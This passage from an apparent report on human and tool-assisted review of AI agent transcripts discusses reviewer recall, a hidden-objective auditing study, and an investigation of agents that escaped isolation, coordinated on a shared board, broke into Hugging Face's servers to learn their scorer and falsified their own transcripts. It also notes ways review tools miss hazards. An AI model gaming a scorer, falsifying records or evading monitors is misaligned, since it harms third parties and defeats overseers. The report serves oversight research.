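With only a few hazards, reviewers' findings overlap too little to estimate the total. If two reviewers report one hazard each, the capture-recapture formula gives a total of one when the hazards are the same and divides by zero when they differ. Capture-recapture is therefore most useful as a warning. A high estimate is a good reason to keep reading, but a low one is weak evidence that no hazards remain.

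### When different knowledge matters more than numbers

Adding similar reviewers helps when people miss hazards through inattention, because the next person may be more alert. It helps much less when everyone lacks the knowledge to recognise the hazard. If each reviewer has a 2% chance of spotting it, ten of them together have only an 18% chance. One person with a relevant background and a 30% chance would be as likely to spot it as about 18 of the others together.

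Code reviewers can miss a vulnerability because they aren't looking for it or because they lack the knowledge to find it. In another experiment, many developers who had missed a vulnerability found it once the researchers warned them that it existed, so they had the necessary knowledge. Another 60 could not find it even after the warning, so adding more reviewers like them would probably not have helped.

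Nielsen and Landauer's data suggest how much specialist knowledge helps. Three groups evaluated an automated telephone banking system. The value of λ was 0.21 for people without usability training, 0.38 for usability specialists, and 0.58 for specialists who also knew that type of system. By the formula, two specialists who knew that type of system would find 82% of the problems, while five people without usability training would find 69%.

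The relevant background for reviewing an agent depends on the agent's task. An accountant, for example, may be better than a programmer at spotting a suspicious payment. The 2013 code-review experiment suggests that years of experience alone are a poor guide to how well a reviewer will do.

Evaluators can find out which kind of reviewer to add by giving several people the same seeded cases. If each person misses different cases, more people like them would catch most of the rest. If they all miss the same ones, evaluators should look for someone with a different background.

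## What experiments on reviewing agent behaviour have found

Few researchers have asked people to review the behaviour of an AI agent whose faults the researchers already knew. They have mostly used simple agents, such as programs that play games, with faults far less serious than the hazards evaluators worry about. Their results are still the most direct evidence of how much people miss when an agent's mistakes are in the behaviour they review.

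### Finding faults in a game-playing agent

The US Army has held after-action reviews since the mid-1970s. After an exercise, a leader asks the soldiers what was supposed to happen, what happened, why, and how to do better. In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) adapted the method for one person assessing an AI agent. The reviewer first predicts what the agent should do next, then watches, describes what it did, suggests why, and says what they would change. People who tried it said it helped them organise their thoughts, but nobody had yet compared them with people who reviewed the agent without it.

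Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. Their 65 participants had each spent at least 10 hours playing strategy games and had never taken a course in AI. They watched an agent play a version of StarCraft II in which two sides buy troops and try to destroy each other's bases. The game paused at two points so that participants could examine a diagram of the agent's reasoning, which showed five moves it had considered, the outcomes it predicted for each, and its estimated chance of winning. They had 10 to 40 minutes per decision to mark anything that looked like a problem.

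Each of the two diagrams contained five known faults. One fault was that the agent predicted its opponent would gain two troops of the same type in a single round, although the opponent had only one building that could produce them, and a building produces one per round. All the faults came from the agent's own errors, but people in a pilot study had rarely found the subtler ones, so the researchers exaggerated some of them. They also cut each diagram down to a part that contained all five faults, and told all participants beforehand that the agent would lose.

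| | With the review procedure (33 people) | Without it (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23% | 8% |
| Precision | 18% | 12% |

The procedure nearly tripled the share of faults that people found. (The paper's figure, that people were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, is an odds ratio.) Even with the procedure, people missed more than three quarters of the faults, although the researchers had adjusted the diagrams to make faults easier to find.

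People without the procedure could move around the diagram as they liked, much like someone exploring a transcript. People with the procedure could start with any of the five moves, but had to finish each one before starting another, and they answered the same questions about every problem they marked. They also spent significantly longer on the task. The experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the extra time, but both would help keep people from quitting early. A transcript reviewer could copy the procedure by writing a line about each stretch of the run before moving on.

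The people who did best tended to check the agent's reasoning against something definite. Some counted troops and found that the totals did not add up, and others noticed predictions that broke the rules of the game. Someone reviewing a transcript could similarly compare what an agent says it did with the tool results.

The precision figures are harder to interpret. Each person who used the procedure made roughly 11 reports that matched none of the ten known faults, but some of those reports may have described real weaknesses. The researchers had told people, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem", but counted a report as correct only if it matched a fault on their list.

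These participants could at least see the agent's reasoning, and behaviour alone may reveal less. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes attempts to build a flawed agent for the game Space Invaders. The first attempts hid parts of the game from an agent. An agent that couldn't see half the screen played only in the other half, which made the flaw obvious. A later flawed agent scored almost as well as a normal one, and people could not tell the two apart by watching them play.

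People do better when the differences between agents are large. In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked 10 people to rank six deliberately altered agents that play a generalised form of noughts and crosses. The rankings were good overall, but people had trouble telling apart agents of similar ability.

Experts may do better too, though the evidence does not include a measure of recall. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), five people who had designed or built an agent searched its reasoning for flaws and found that it had not fully learned some key rules of its game. They started with games the agent had lost, because errors had probably contributed to those losses. Nobody had a full list of the flaws, and the experts could easily have missed errors that never made the agent lose.

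### Approving an agent's plan

Some agents show the user a plan before they act. A plan is much shorter than a transcript, so flaws in it should be easier to find.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested 248 people using an assistant built on GPT-3.5 for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Each task had a plan, and three of the six plans were flawed. People said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers expected the session to take 30 to 40 minutes, or five to seven minutes per task, including the questions.

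Among the 127 people who could not edit the plans, between 3% and 21% distrusted each flawed plan, depending on the plan and the group, with an average of about 13%. They also distrusted the three sound plans about 13% of the time, so their distrust did not indicate which plans were flawed.

The assistant completed the credit card task correctly 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake. The currency task is a better test because its plan always failed. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the assistant could take only one action per step. About 84% of the people who could not edit this plan trusted it.

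The other 121 people could edit the plans, and had learned in a tutorial that each step should contain one action. Even so, only 10–13% of them ended up with a correct result on the currency task. Editing also made sound plans worse. On an alarm-setting task, the share of correct results fell from about 92% to under 80%. People who review finished transcripts cannot do this kind of damage. If they flag a harmless run, someone only has to spend time checking it, so they can be more suspicious than people who edit plans.

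Some people also approved or corrected each action as the assistant carried out the plan. This helped with a trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the assistant often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Among people who could not edit the plan, supervising the actions raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%.

He and colleagues think people trusted the flawed plans because they looked plausible, with numbered steps that covered most of the request. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, and professional evaluators would probably be more careful. But current agents write far more convincingly than GPT-3.5 did.

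### Auditing runs and agreeing on the cause

In October 2026, human reviewers audited an agent's attempts at WebArena-Lite, a test with 165 tasks on copies of websites such as shops and forums. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran GPT 5.5 on every task in four settings. An automatic evaluator marked 468 of these runs as failures. The reviewers examined all 468 and found that 47 (10%) had succeeded. In many cases, the evaluator had rejected a correct answer because of its format.

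The reviewers relied mainly on the state of the website and on screenshots, and gave least weight to the agent's own notes. This was sensible because the notes were often wrong. In one setting, the agent had written that the task was 100% complete in seven of the 102 runs that had actually failed.

This audit can't measure recall, because nobody had an independent list of the evaluator's mistakes. The reviewers also opened only runs that the evaluator had marked as failures, so they would not have seen an agent complete a task by doing something dangerous.

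For each of the 102 failures, a reviewer also identified the first error that seriously reduced the agent's chance of finishing, and chose one main cause from 16 categories. The most common cause, found in 32 runs, was scrolling up and down without finding anything new. Unclear cases went to a second reviewer. Gan and colleagues describe how they would measure agreement on runs that two people had labelled independently, but give no figure. Two people can easily blame different steps for the same failure, so agreement on the cause is probably lower than in the customer-service check described earlier, where two teams only had to judge whether each task was faulty. Recording only one main cause could also encourage reviewers to stop at the first adequate explanation.

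High agreement between reviewers does not guarantee accuracy. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), two AI models labelled failures in 10,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They agreed on 86% of conversations when they read the transcripts, and on 94% when they instead read a short report of warning signs that three models, including these two, had tagged. But because both read the same report, neither could see anything it left out. Human reviewers who work from a shared summary could agree more often for the same reason.

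Potts and Sudhof then used one of the models to label 100,000 conversations. It marked 63% of them as containing a failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Some of these users may have noticed the failure and left. Still, an evaluator who reads only the conversations in which users complained would miss most of the failures.

### Searching for a hidden objective

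The faults in these studies were ordinary mistakes that no agent was trying to conceal. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could find something that a model had learned to hide. Developers often train a language model by using a second model, called a reward model, to score its answers. The researchers wrote fictional documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the errors. It began to exploit the other five too, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. They also trained it not to admit this.

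Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. Three had its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and a large sample of its training data. Two of these three could also use sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features and show which texts activate each one. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies.

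| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, autoencoders | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, autoencoders | Yes | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data | Yes | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Messages only | No | Over 14 | Over 70 |

All three successful teams solved the problem by finding the fictional documents in the training data. In team 1, a single researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One feature responded to texts about errors in reward models. Team 2 chatted with the model and listed its odd habits, such as adding a film recommendation to an unrelated answer. The team then used the list as an input, and the same kind of feature became active.

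Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's private notes and had the model continue them hundreds of times. The continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for in the data. But the team had already found the documents slightly earlier, by searching for a fictional person's name that appeared in both parts of the data. That overlap was an accident of how the researchers had generated their texts.

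The documents made up 0.01% of the 4.5 million texts in the main data sample, or about 450. Someone who read 200 texts at random would have had a 2% chance of seeing one. The exercise shows that people can find something this rare if they can query the material and follow up what they learn, rather than having to read it in order. It doesn't show which kind of access mattered most, because Team 4 lacked both the weights and the data and also consisted of outside researchers, while the other teams included Anthropic staff.

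The three successes are also weaker evidence than they appear. Teams 1 and 2 began as one team, which the organisers split after one member solved the problem in 90 minutes, before most of the others were awake. The documents stated the secret outright, and real training data might contain nothing so explicit. However, the researchers had trained the model to keep its secret, which may have made the task harder than a realistic one.

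The greatest difference from ordinary review is that the teams knew there was something to find. They had been told to look for concerning behaviour, and that they would later have to explain one particular behaviour and list others with the same root cause. Team 1 was led to the answer by a sentence that came from the wording of these instructions. Knowing that an answer existed also gave people a reason to continue after a dead end. Two teams spent time on the model's belief that the year was 2025, which turned out to be irrelevant. Someone reviewing an apparently normal model might have stopped there and reported finding nothing serious.

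But people can still fail when they know that something may be wrong. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues reported in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (November 2026) that AI-assisted auditors with 90 minutes per transcript could barely distinguish sabotaged from honest work, with an AUROC of 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen audit of sabotaged work has a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen audit of honest work, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

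### How common the faults were

In this report's running example, 0.05% of transcripts contain a hazard. The reviewers in these studies were looking for things that were hundreds or thousands of times more common in their material. The hidden-objective exercise is a partial exception because the revealing documents were rare, although every team was investigating a model that certainly had the defect.

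| Study | What people reviewed | Prevalence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and colleagues | 2 decisions by a game-playing agent | 100%, with five faults in each | Recall of 23% with the procedure, 8% without |
| He and colleagues | 6 plans | 50% | About 13% of flawed plans distrusted by people who could not edit them |
| Gan and colleagues | 468 runs marked as failures | At least 10% wrongly marked | Recall unknown |
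| Marks and colleagues | 1 model and its training data | 100% for the model, 0.01% for the documents | 3 of 4 teams succeeded |
| Shenoy and colleagues | 22 research transcripts | 55% | AUROC of 0.59 |

Because of the prevalence effect, these studies probably overstate recall for rare hazards. Reviewers of real transcripts would probably flag a smaller share of harmless runs than these participants did, but their precision would still be much lower.

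In the road-hazard experiment, the drivers' criterion rose by 0.75 as hazards became rarer. If the people who used the review procedure in the StarCraft experiment became stricter by the same amount, and could still tell faults from sound reasoning just as well, their recall would fall from 23% to about 7%. This is only a rough illustration, because looking for several faults in a diagram is a different task from answering yes or no to a clip.

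Other features of these studies could lead them to understate how well professional evaluators would do. Most participants in the game and planning experiments had little relevant training and limited time, and the faults were often subtle and harmless. An agent that breaks into a real company's systems may be easier to recognise than one that miscounts troops. Nobody has measured whether these differences outweigh the effect of rarity.

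The uncertainty about recall greatly affects what a clean review can establish. With the 70% recall assumed earlier, reporting no hazards in 200 random transcripts rules out prevalences above about 2.1%. With 23% recall, the same result rules out only prevalences above about 6%, and with 7% recall, only those above about 21%.

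## What interactive tools add to human exploration

Software now lets reviewers query agent transcripts, much as the successful teams in Marks and colleagues' exercise queried the training data. It clearly helps people more quickly answer questions about a large collection. There is much less evidence that it leads them to hazards they had not thought to ask about.

### What the tools do to a collection

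Two interactive tools are Docent, from the nonprofit Transluce, and Inspect Scout, an open-source program that AISI built with Meridian Labs. Both store each transcript with details such as the model, the task and the score.

Reviewers usually start by filtering runs by their details. In Scout, these include the number of messages, any error and any limit that ended the run, so a reviewer can quickly list the timeouts or the suspiciously short successes. But filtering hides every run that doesn't match. In a walkthrough of Docent, Transluce keeps only failed runs and then searches them for faults in the test environment. That makes sense for this purpose, but it would exclude a run in which an agent stole a password and then completed its task.

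Keyword search also helps people choose which transcripts to open, and it takes them straight to the matching line. An example search in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* looks for "password", "secret" and "token" in the agent's own messages. It would miss a password that appeared only in a tool result, or an agent that wrote "login details" instead.

A reviewer can search by meaning by describing a behaviour and having a language-model scanner check each transcript for it and explain each decision. The more accurate the model is, the more this helps the reviewer open relevant transcripts and notice the behaviour in them. But the model can judge only the text it receives. One Scout function for preparing transcripts leaves out system messages by default. These often contain the developer's instructions to the agent, so without them the model may not be able to tell that the agent broke one.

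Clustering sorts similar results into groups. It helps reviewers decide what to open and can show that an odd event has happened more than once, which is a reason to pursue it. A sample program in Transluce's *Analysis Plans* takes 100 transcripts, has one model describe the agent's mistakes in each, and has another sort the descriptions into 5–10 categories. With 10,000 transcripts and ten categories, each category would contain 1,000 transcripts on average, and reviewers could easily miss a hazard with only five cases. Transluce also suggests prompting for failures that are "prevalent" and specific enough to fix. This suits a developer who wants to improve an agent, but it directs attention away from rare catastrophes.

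Summaries let people look at far more runs, but show them only what the summariser included. The sample program prompts for "any mistakes the agent made". An agent that broke into a real system and achieved its goal may not have made a mistake in that sense, so the summary might omit the break-in. Summaries can also influence what people look for when they open the transcript, as other early explanations do.

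Reviewers can also ask a language model questions, which mainly helps them pursue something they have already noticed. Meridian Labs' *Workflow* suggests pasting a transcript into a chat and asking what happened or why the agent failed. Docent can take a question about a whole collection of transcripts, plan a set of filters and model readings, and write a report. Leading questions are a risk, and Transluce warns that a model asked to compare two transcripts will probably describe a difference even if none exists. It recommends that the model measure each transcript separately, for example by how long the agent spent exploring files, and that the reviewer then compare the results.

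Finally, both tools link a model's explanation to the messages it refers to. This saves reviewers a lot of searching, since one transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The links let a reviewer check whether a reported hazard is real, but hazards that the model failed to report have no links. According to Transluce, each step in Docent can cite only what it received. A step that reads summaries therefore can't cite the passages behind them.

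### Asking questions instead of watching highlights

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) tested whether people understand a faulty agent better when they can choose what to see. The agent drove a car on a simulated motorway. Users picked a starting situation, an ending situation and something that had to change or stay the same in between, such as the car's lane. The program searched recordings of the agent and showed up to four matching clips. Its search algorithm always finds a match if the recordings contain one, whereas a language model can miss it.

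Thirteen people who had taken a course in AI took part. Eight could make queries, and five watched a fixed summary of 40 clips that an algorithm had chosen for importance and variety. The agent drove normally until a certain event, such as being in a particular lane near another car, and then drove differently. The first task was to pick this trigger from four options. All eight with queries succeeded, and for six of them the answer was obvious as soon as they queried the right option. The other five had to wait for a trigger to turn up in the clips, and said they had mostly chosen the one they saw most often.

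In the next task, people learned that the agent sometimes tried to hit other cars, watched two clips of this and guessed what triggered it. They then used their tool to test the guess. Six of the eight people with queries changed their answer, and four of the new answers were better and none were worse. Only one of the five people with the summary changed her answer, and her new one was worse.

These results suggest that queries help people pursue a suspicion, and even give up a wrong one. With so few participants, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The experiment also provides little evidence about finding unexpected hazards, because the researchers had told everyone that the agent was faulty and an expert had chosen the situations in the menus. In an earlier test of the software, users wanted to ask about speed and distance, which the menus did not include. Someone using those menus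 could not have searched for a fault that occurred only at high speed.

### Automatic warnings about known faults

Other tools detect signs of trouble automatically. *RLExplorer* monitors an agent during training and displays a warning when it detects a known symptom, such as the agent repeating the same action. In *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024) planted five faults in a short training program and asked 15 developers to find them. The developers searched by hand for 15 minutes, then with the tool for another 10.

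Developers working by hand found an average of 0.87 faults, or 17%, even though the researchers had marked where the faults were. Six found none. With the tool, the developers found another 3.13 on average, about three quarters of those that remained. They also took about half as long to diagnose each one.

Some of this improvement may have come from practice, since everyone used the tool second, on a program they had already studied for 15 minutes. The planted faults also suited the tool. For example, one made the agent stop exploring too early, a symptom the tool checks for. In a separate test, the tool diagnosed 10 of 12 real faults from a programming forum. It missed an error in the reward calculation because none of its checks covered that calculation, but it did warn that the agent was not becoming more certain as it learned. A general warning like this can help people find a fault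 that nobody wrote a check for, but they still have to work out the cause.

### Checking a web agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Its interface shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

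In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the 12 attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and made up an estimate. Only three of the six people affected noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. In another task, the user believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, when the cart contained only two.

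The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this, because the sequence of steps can look sensible even when the agent carried out one of them badly.

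The researchers then built a new interface around the list. It marked each requirement with a tick, a question mark or a cross, and linked it to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people each checked four answers with the original interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
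| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface because people wrongly rejected no correct answers, compared with two with the original interface. The detailed results imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, a recall of 54%.

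The change in confidence may be more serious. With the original interface, people's average confidence was 3.6 when they missed an error and 5.0 when they rightly accepted a correct answer. Evaluators could therefore have found many of the missed errors by rechecking answers accepted with low confidence. With the new interface, the averages were 4.8 and 4.7, so confidence no longer helped identify missed errors. This comparison is rough because people missed only 11 errors with each interface.

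The ticks may have been part of the problem. The researchers added them by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. Any tool that summarises a transcript could repeat an agent's false statements unless it checks them against the results of the agent's tool calls.

In all three studies, each person had only a few runs to check, so the results don't show whether a better display would help someone find one bad run among thousands.

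### A tool for finding inputs that cause failures

An older experiment measured how much a tool speeds up the search for failures, though people created the failures rather than finding them in existing records. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which a character was injured. Contractors then tried to write continuations with injuries that the classifier would accept. Some had a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower that score.

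The researchers added many of the successful examples to the classifier's training data, a method called adversarial training, and had contractors attack the classifier again. The table gives the average time the contractors needed to find one failure.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

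The tool saved 35–40% of the time in both cases. The times also showed an improvement that random sampling did not. Among about 100,000 ordinary continuations, 2,447 contained an injury, and the classifier missed two of these both before and after adversarial training. The time people take to find a failure can therefore be a useful measure when failures are too rare to count.

But that measure depends on who is looking. Most of the contractors' examples involved indirect injuries, such as a hint that a character had died in the past. After about an hour with the same tool, one of the researchers produced a continuation in which a man's heart explodes and "he died instantly". Ziegler and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the researchers using different strategies from the contractors. Evaluators who had seen only the contractors' examples might have concluded that the remaining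 failures were mild. This single example is not a controlled comparison, but it is a reason not to judge a system's worst behaviour by what one group finds.

### Slow responses and unexamined data

Even a short delay in an interactive tool can make people explore less. In 2014, Zhicheng Liu and Jeffrey Heer published an experiment in which people explored large data sets with interactive charts, sometimes with an extra half-second delay. With the delay, people were less active, examined less of the data, and made observations and formed hypotheses at a lower rate. Those who started with the slower version remained less productive after they switched to the faster one.

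Filters and keyword searches can be almost as fast as those charts, but having a language model read thousands of transcripts takes much longer. Scout can send these requests in batches at about half the usual price, and Meridian Labs notes that a batch usually finishes within an hour but can take up to 24 hours. Nobody seems to have tested whether waits this long discourage questions in the same way. People can do other work while they wait, and may think more carefully about what to ask. But they are probably less likely to ask questions on a whim, and those questions might turn up something unexpected.

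Tools can also show people what they have not yet examined. Ali Sarvghad, Melanie Tory and Narges Mahyar tested this in 2017 with charting software whose menus showed which columns of a data set the user had already looked at and in which combinations. People with these displays asked more questions and made more main findings. They explored more broadly and in no less depth. In an earlier study by Sarvghad and Tory, a similar display helped people who took over a colleague's analysis see more quickly what was unexplored.

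This seems to conflict with the finding that showing people which parts of a picture they have not searched does not make them more thorough, but the tasks differ. Someone searching a picture already knows what to look for, while someone exploring a data set has to think of questions, and seeing an unused column can suggest one.

Transcript tools already store the details needed to display which kinds of runs a reviewer has opened. Such a display could show, for instance, that a reviewer had opened 60 failed runs but no successful runs by the newest model. It would not show whether the reviewer had paid attention to those runs, and it could not point to a kind of behaviour that no stored detail describes.

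### Wider coverage or faster answers

The case that tools widen coverage rests mostly on arithmetic. A person who spent ten minutes on each transcript would need almost 1,700 hours to read 10,000 of them. If a model summarised each transcript in 30 words, the person could read all the summaries in about 20 hours. If five of the transcripts contained a hazard, each hazard had a 50% chance of appearing in its summary, and the reader noticed half of those that appeared, the reader would have a 76% chance of noticing at least one. If they spent the 20 hours reading 120 random transcripts instead, their chance would be about 4%, even if they recognised the hazard in 70% of the hazardous transcripts they opened.

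Even if summaries mentioned only one hazard in 20, reading them would have a 12% chance of success in this example, which is still better than random reading. But this assumes that each summary is equally likely to mention the hazard, regardless of what the others mention. If the summariser treats a certain kind of hazard as routine, it may leave out all five, and even reading every summary would not reveal them.

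A search for a specific behaviour depends even more on what people think to look for. Suppose a model flags 80% of the transcripts that contain the behaviour and 1% of all others. If all five hazards are of that kind, it will flag about 104 transcripts, and a reviewer who recognises 70% of the hazards they open has a 98% chance of reporting at least one. If the hazards are of a different kind, and the model flags them no more often than harmless transcripts, the chance is about 3%, roughly the same as for 104 random transcripts. A wrong guess therefore wastes little more than the reading time, unless the reviewer concludes that the collection is safe because a program has read all of it.

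The experiments mostly support the other claim, that tools help people answer questions they already had more quickly. ASQ-IT's users had a fault to explain, Magentic-UI's users had an answer to check, and the contractors knew they were looking for injuries. RLExplorer drew attention to faults that developers had overlooked, but mainly ones its designers had anticipated. The best evidence for wider exploration comes from Sarvghad and colleagues, whose participants explored ordinary tables of data rather than agent behaviour.

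Better comparisons would help show which tools work best. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, reviewed earlier studies of tools for explaining agents and found none that compared several methods directly on a controlled set of faults. In one study, a tool raised the share of people who identified a flawed game-playing agent from 57% to 90%, but that result covers only one method. The researchers propose giving each method to an AI coding agent and measuring how well it repairs a broken agent. This would be much cheaper than recruiting people, though the results might not apply to human reviewers.

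To test a tool for exploring transcripts, evaluators could give two groups the same collection and the same number of hours, but give only one group the tool. They could plant some hazards that the instructions describe and others that they don't mention. If the group with the tool found more of the described hazards but no more of the others, the tool would be speeding up the search for hazards people already knew to look for, without widening it. The group without the tool would need access to every transcript, because a small, preselected set would remove the problem the tools are meant to solve.

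## The Hugging Face investigation: searching 1,300 long transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym and meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board. Between July 11 and 13, about 700 of these agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face's servers, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer for their tasks worked.

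Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, then spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done and why. Their inquiry is a field test of exploratory review on real transcripts, with no known correct answers to check the findings against.

METR reports that the three had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and over 70,000 messages and files from the board. At 250 words a minute, a million tokens takes about 50 hours to read. If all three had read for 12 hours a day, they would have finished about four transcripts of that length. They had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of model credits that OpenAI provided.

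### What the first transcripts left out

The original plan was a single two-day visit at the end of July. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more, but they did not get the full contents of the board until late on the last day. In their draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

On a second visit, on August 5 and 6, the investigators learned that OpenAI staff had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used. By the end of the visit, the investigators understood much better how the agents had reasoned about ethical limits and what kinds of messages they had sent. They were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was.

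For the third visit, on August 15 and 16, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for contact with the message board, regardless of what the agent had done there.

The investigators' account then changed greatly. Greenblatt writes that they first learned on this visit about the broad structure of the agents' joint projects, the role of one agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others, and the fact that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They didn't reach a decent understanding of many of these findings until the final day. Part of the coordinating agent's name, "PHASEONE", had been in the messages all along, but the investigators had taken it for a phase of a project.

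Much of this delay came from the way OpenAI selected the first set. The attack grew out of joint projects to fool the scorer, which agents had worked on for days beforehand. An agent that worked only on those projects would have left few signs of a break-in, so a search for such signs would probably have missed it. The first set was therefore better evidence of how the agents attacked Hugging Face than of why. Purposive sampling usually has this weakness, and the investigators could not correct it themselves because they had to request data from OpenAI instead of searching its systems directly.

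The first set of transcripts also lacked most of the attack. During the second visit, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and searched the set for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts in more detail and found the writers of six. In a larger check of about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, OpenAI traced 25% to agents in the set.

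These gaps also made it harder to connect one agent's transcript with another's. A random quarter of the agents would include both sides of only about 6% of exchanges, compared with about 90% if the set included 95% of the agents. Agents that worked together were probably more likely to end up in the smaller set together, so the investigators may have had both sides of more than 6% of exchanges, but they would still not have had both sides of most exchanges.

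The new sample explains only part of the progress, because the investigators also had more time, could run more AI analysis at once, and asked different questions. At least 96 of the final transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified records. If these were as common in the first set, about 20 of its 285 transcripts had them. But on the second visit, the investigators had told the model to search for attempts to deceive or hide from people, while the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer. The investigators found the first examples on the third visit, when they followed up an earlier search for deception that had missed them. Defining deception too narrowly probably delayed this discovery at least as much as the choice of transcripts did.

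If the investigators had stopped after the planned two days, they would have missed central parts of what happened. Their understanding was still changing on the sixth day, so a fourth visit might well have changed it again.

### Checking coverage against a second record

The investigators repeated their tracing exercise on the final set. They drew 100 random messages from July 7 to 13 and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that produced each one. According to METR, the agent found the exact action for 93 messages. It attributed six more to agents in the set without finding the action, mostly because a transcript broke off early or was missing some activity. It could not identify the writer of the remaining message.

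METR concludes that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because many transcripts have gaps, it estimates that the set contains only a bit over 90% of that activity. With one failure in a sample of 100, we can reject any share below about 95%, at the same confidence level as the rule of three. "Well over 95%" is therefore a reasonable best estimate, but the sample doesn't guarantee it.

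This check was possible because the board provided a second record of the same events. Capture-recapture relies on what reviewers have found, so it can badly underestimate hazards that all of them tend to miss. With the board, the investigators could sample messages that nobody had noticed or considered important. Other evaluators could similarly pick random entries from network logs and check whether each one appears in a transcript they hold.

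The check also helped the investigators get a fuller set of transcripts. After the second visit, they warned in their revised draft that they could be missing important events, because their 285 transcripts seemed to cover less than half of the attack. OpenAI repeated the analysis, reached a similar result and invited them back to study the fuller set. Without the check, they could have assumed that their account was complete.

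However, the estimate covers only the main message board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, although METR's scans suggest that only a small minority of messages were sent that way. The AI agent that traced messages to their writers could also make mistakes. Failing to find a writer makes coverage look too low, and matching a message to the wrong agent makes it look too high. Failures to find writers probably explain why the first search found three messages and OpenAI's found six.

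Above all, the 90% refers to the transcripts the investigators held, not those they read. They personally read many messages and selected passages from many transcripts, usually ones an AI analyst had picked out. They also read some random passages, but METR doesn't report how much of the collection a person examined. At 50 hours of reading per million tokens, they can only have read a tiny share of it.

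### What the AI analysts got wrong

The analysts were agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The investigators had the model search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents without any clear benefit to the agent's own task. It listed the most relevant passages and rated each from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports for the investigators.

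One of the twelve searches looked for agents that tried to warn a human about the cheating or the attack. It found none that did, and between three and six that briefly considered it. A person reading passages at random would have been very unlikely to find such rare cases. But nobody knows how many the model missed, because the investigators had no independent count.

The analysts' searches produced well over a thousand pages for people to read. These were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the final searches. Two of these covered large joint projects and team structures, which were central to the story.

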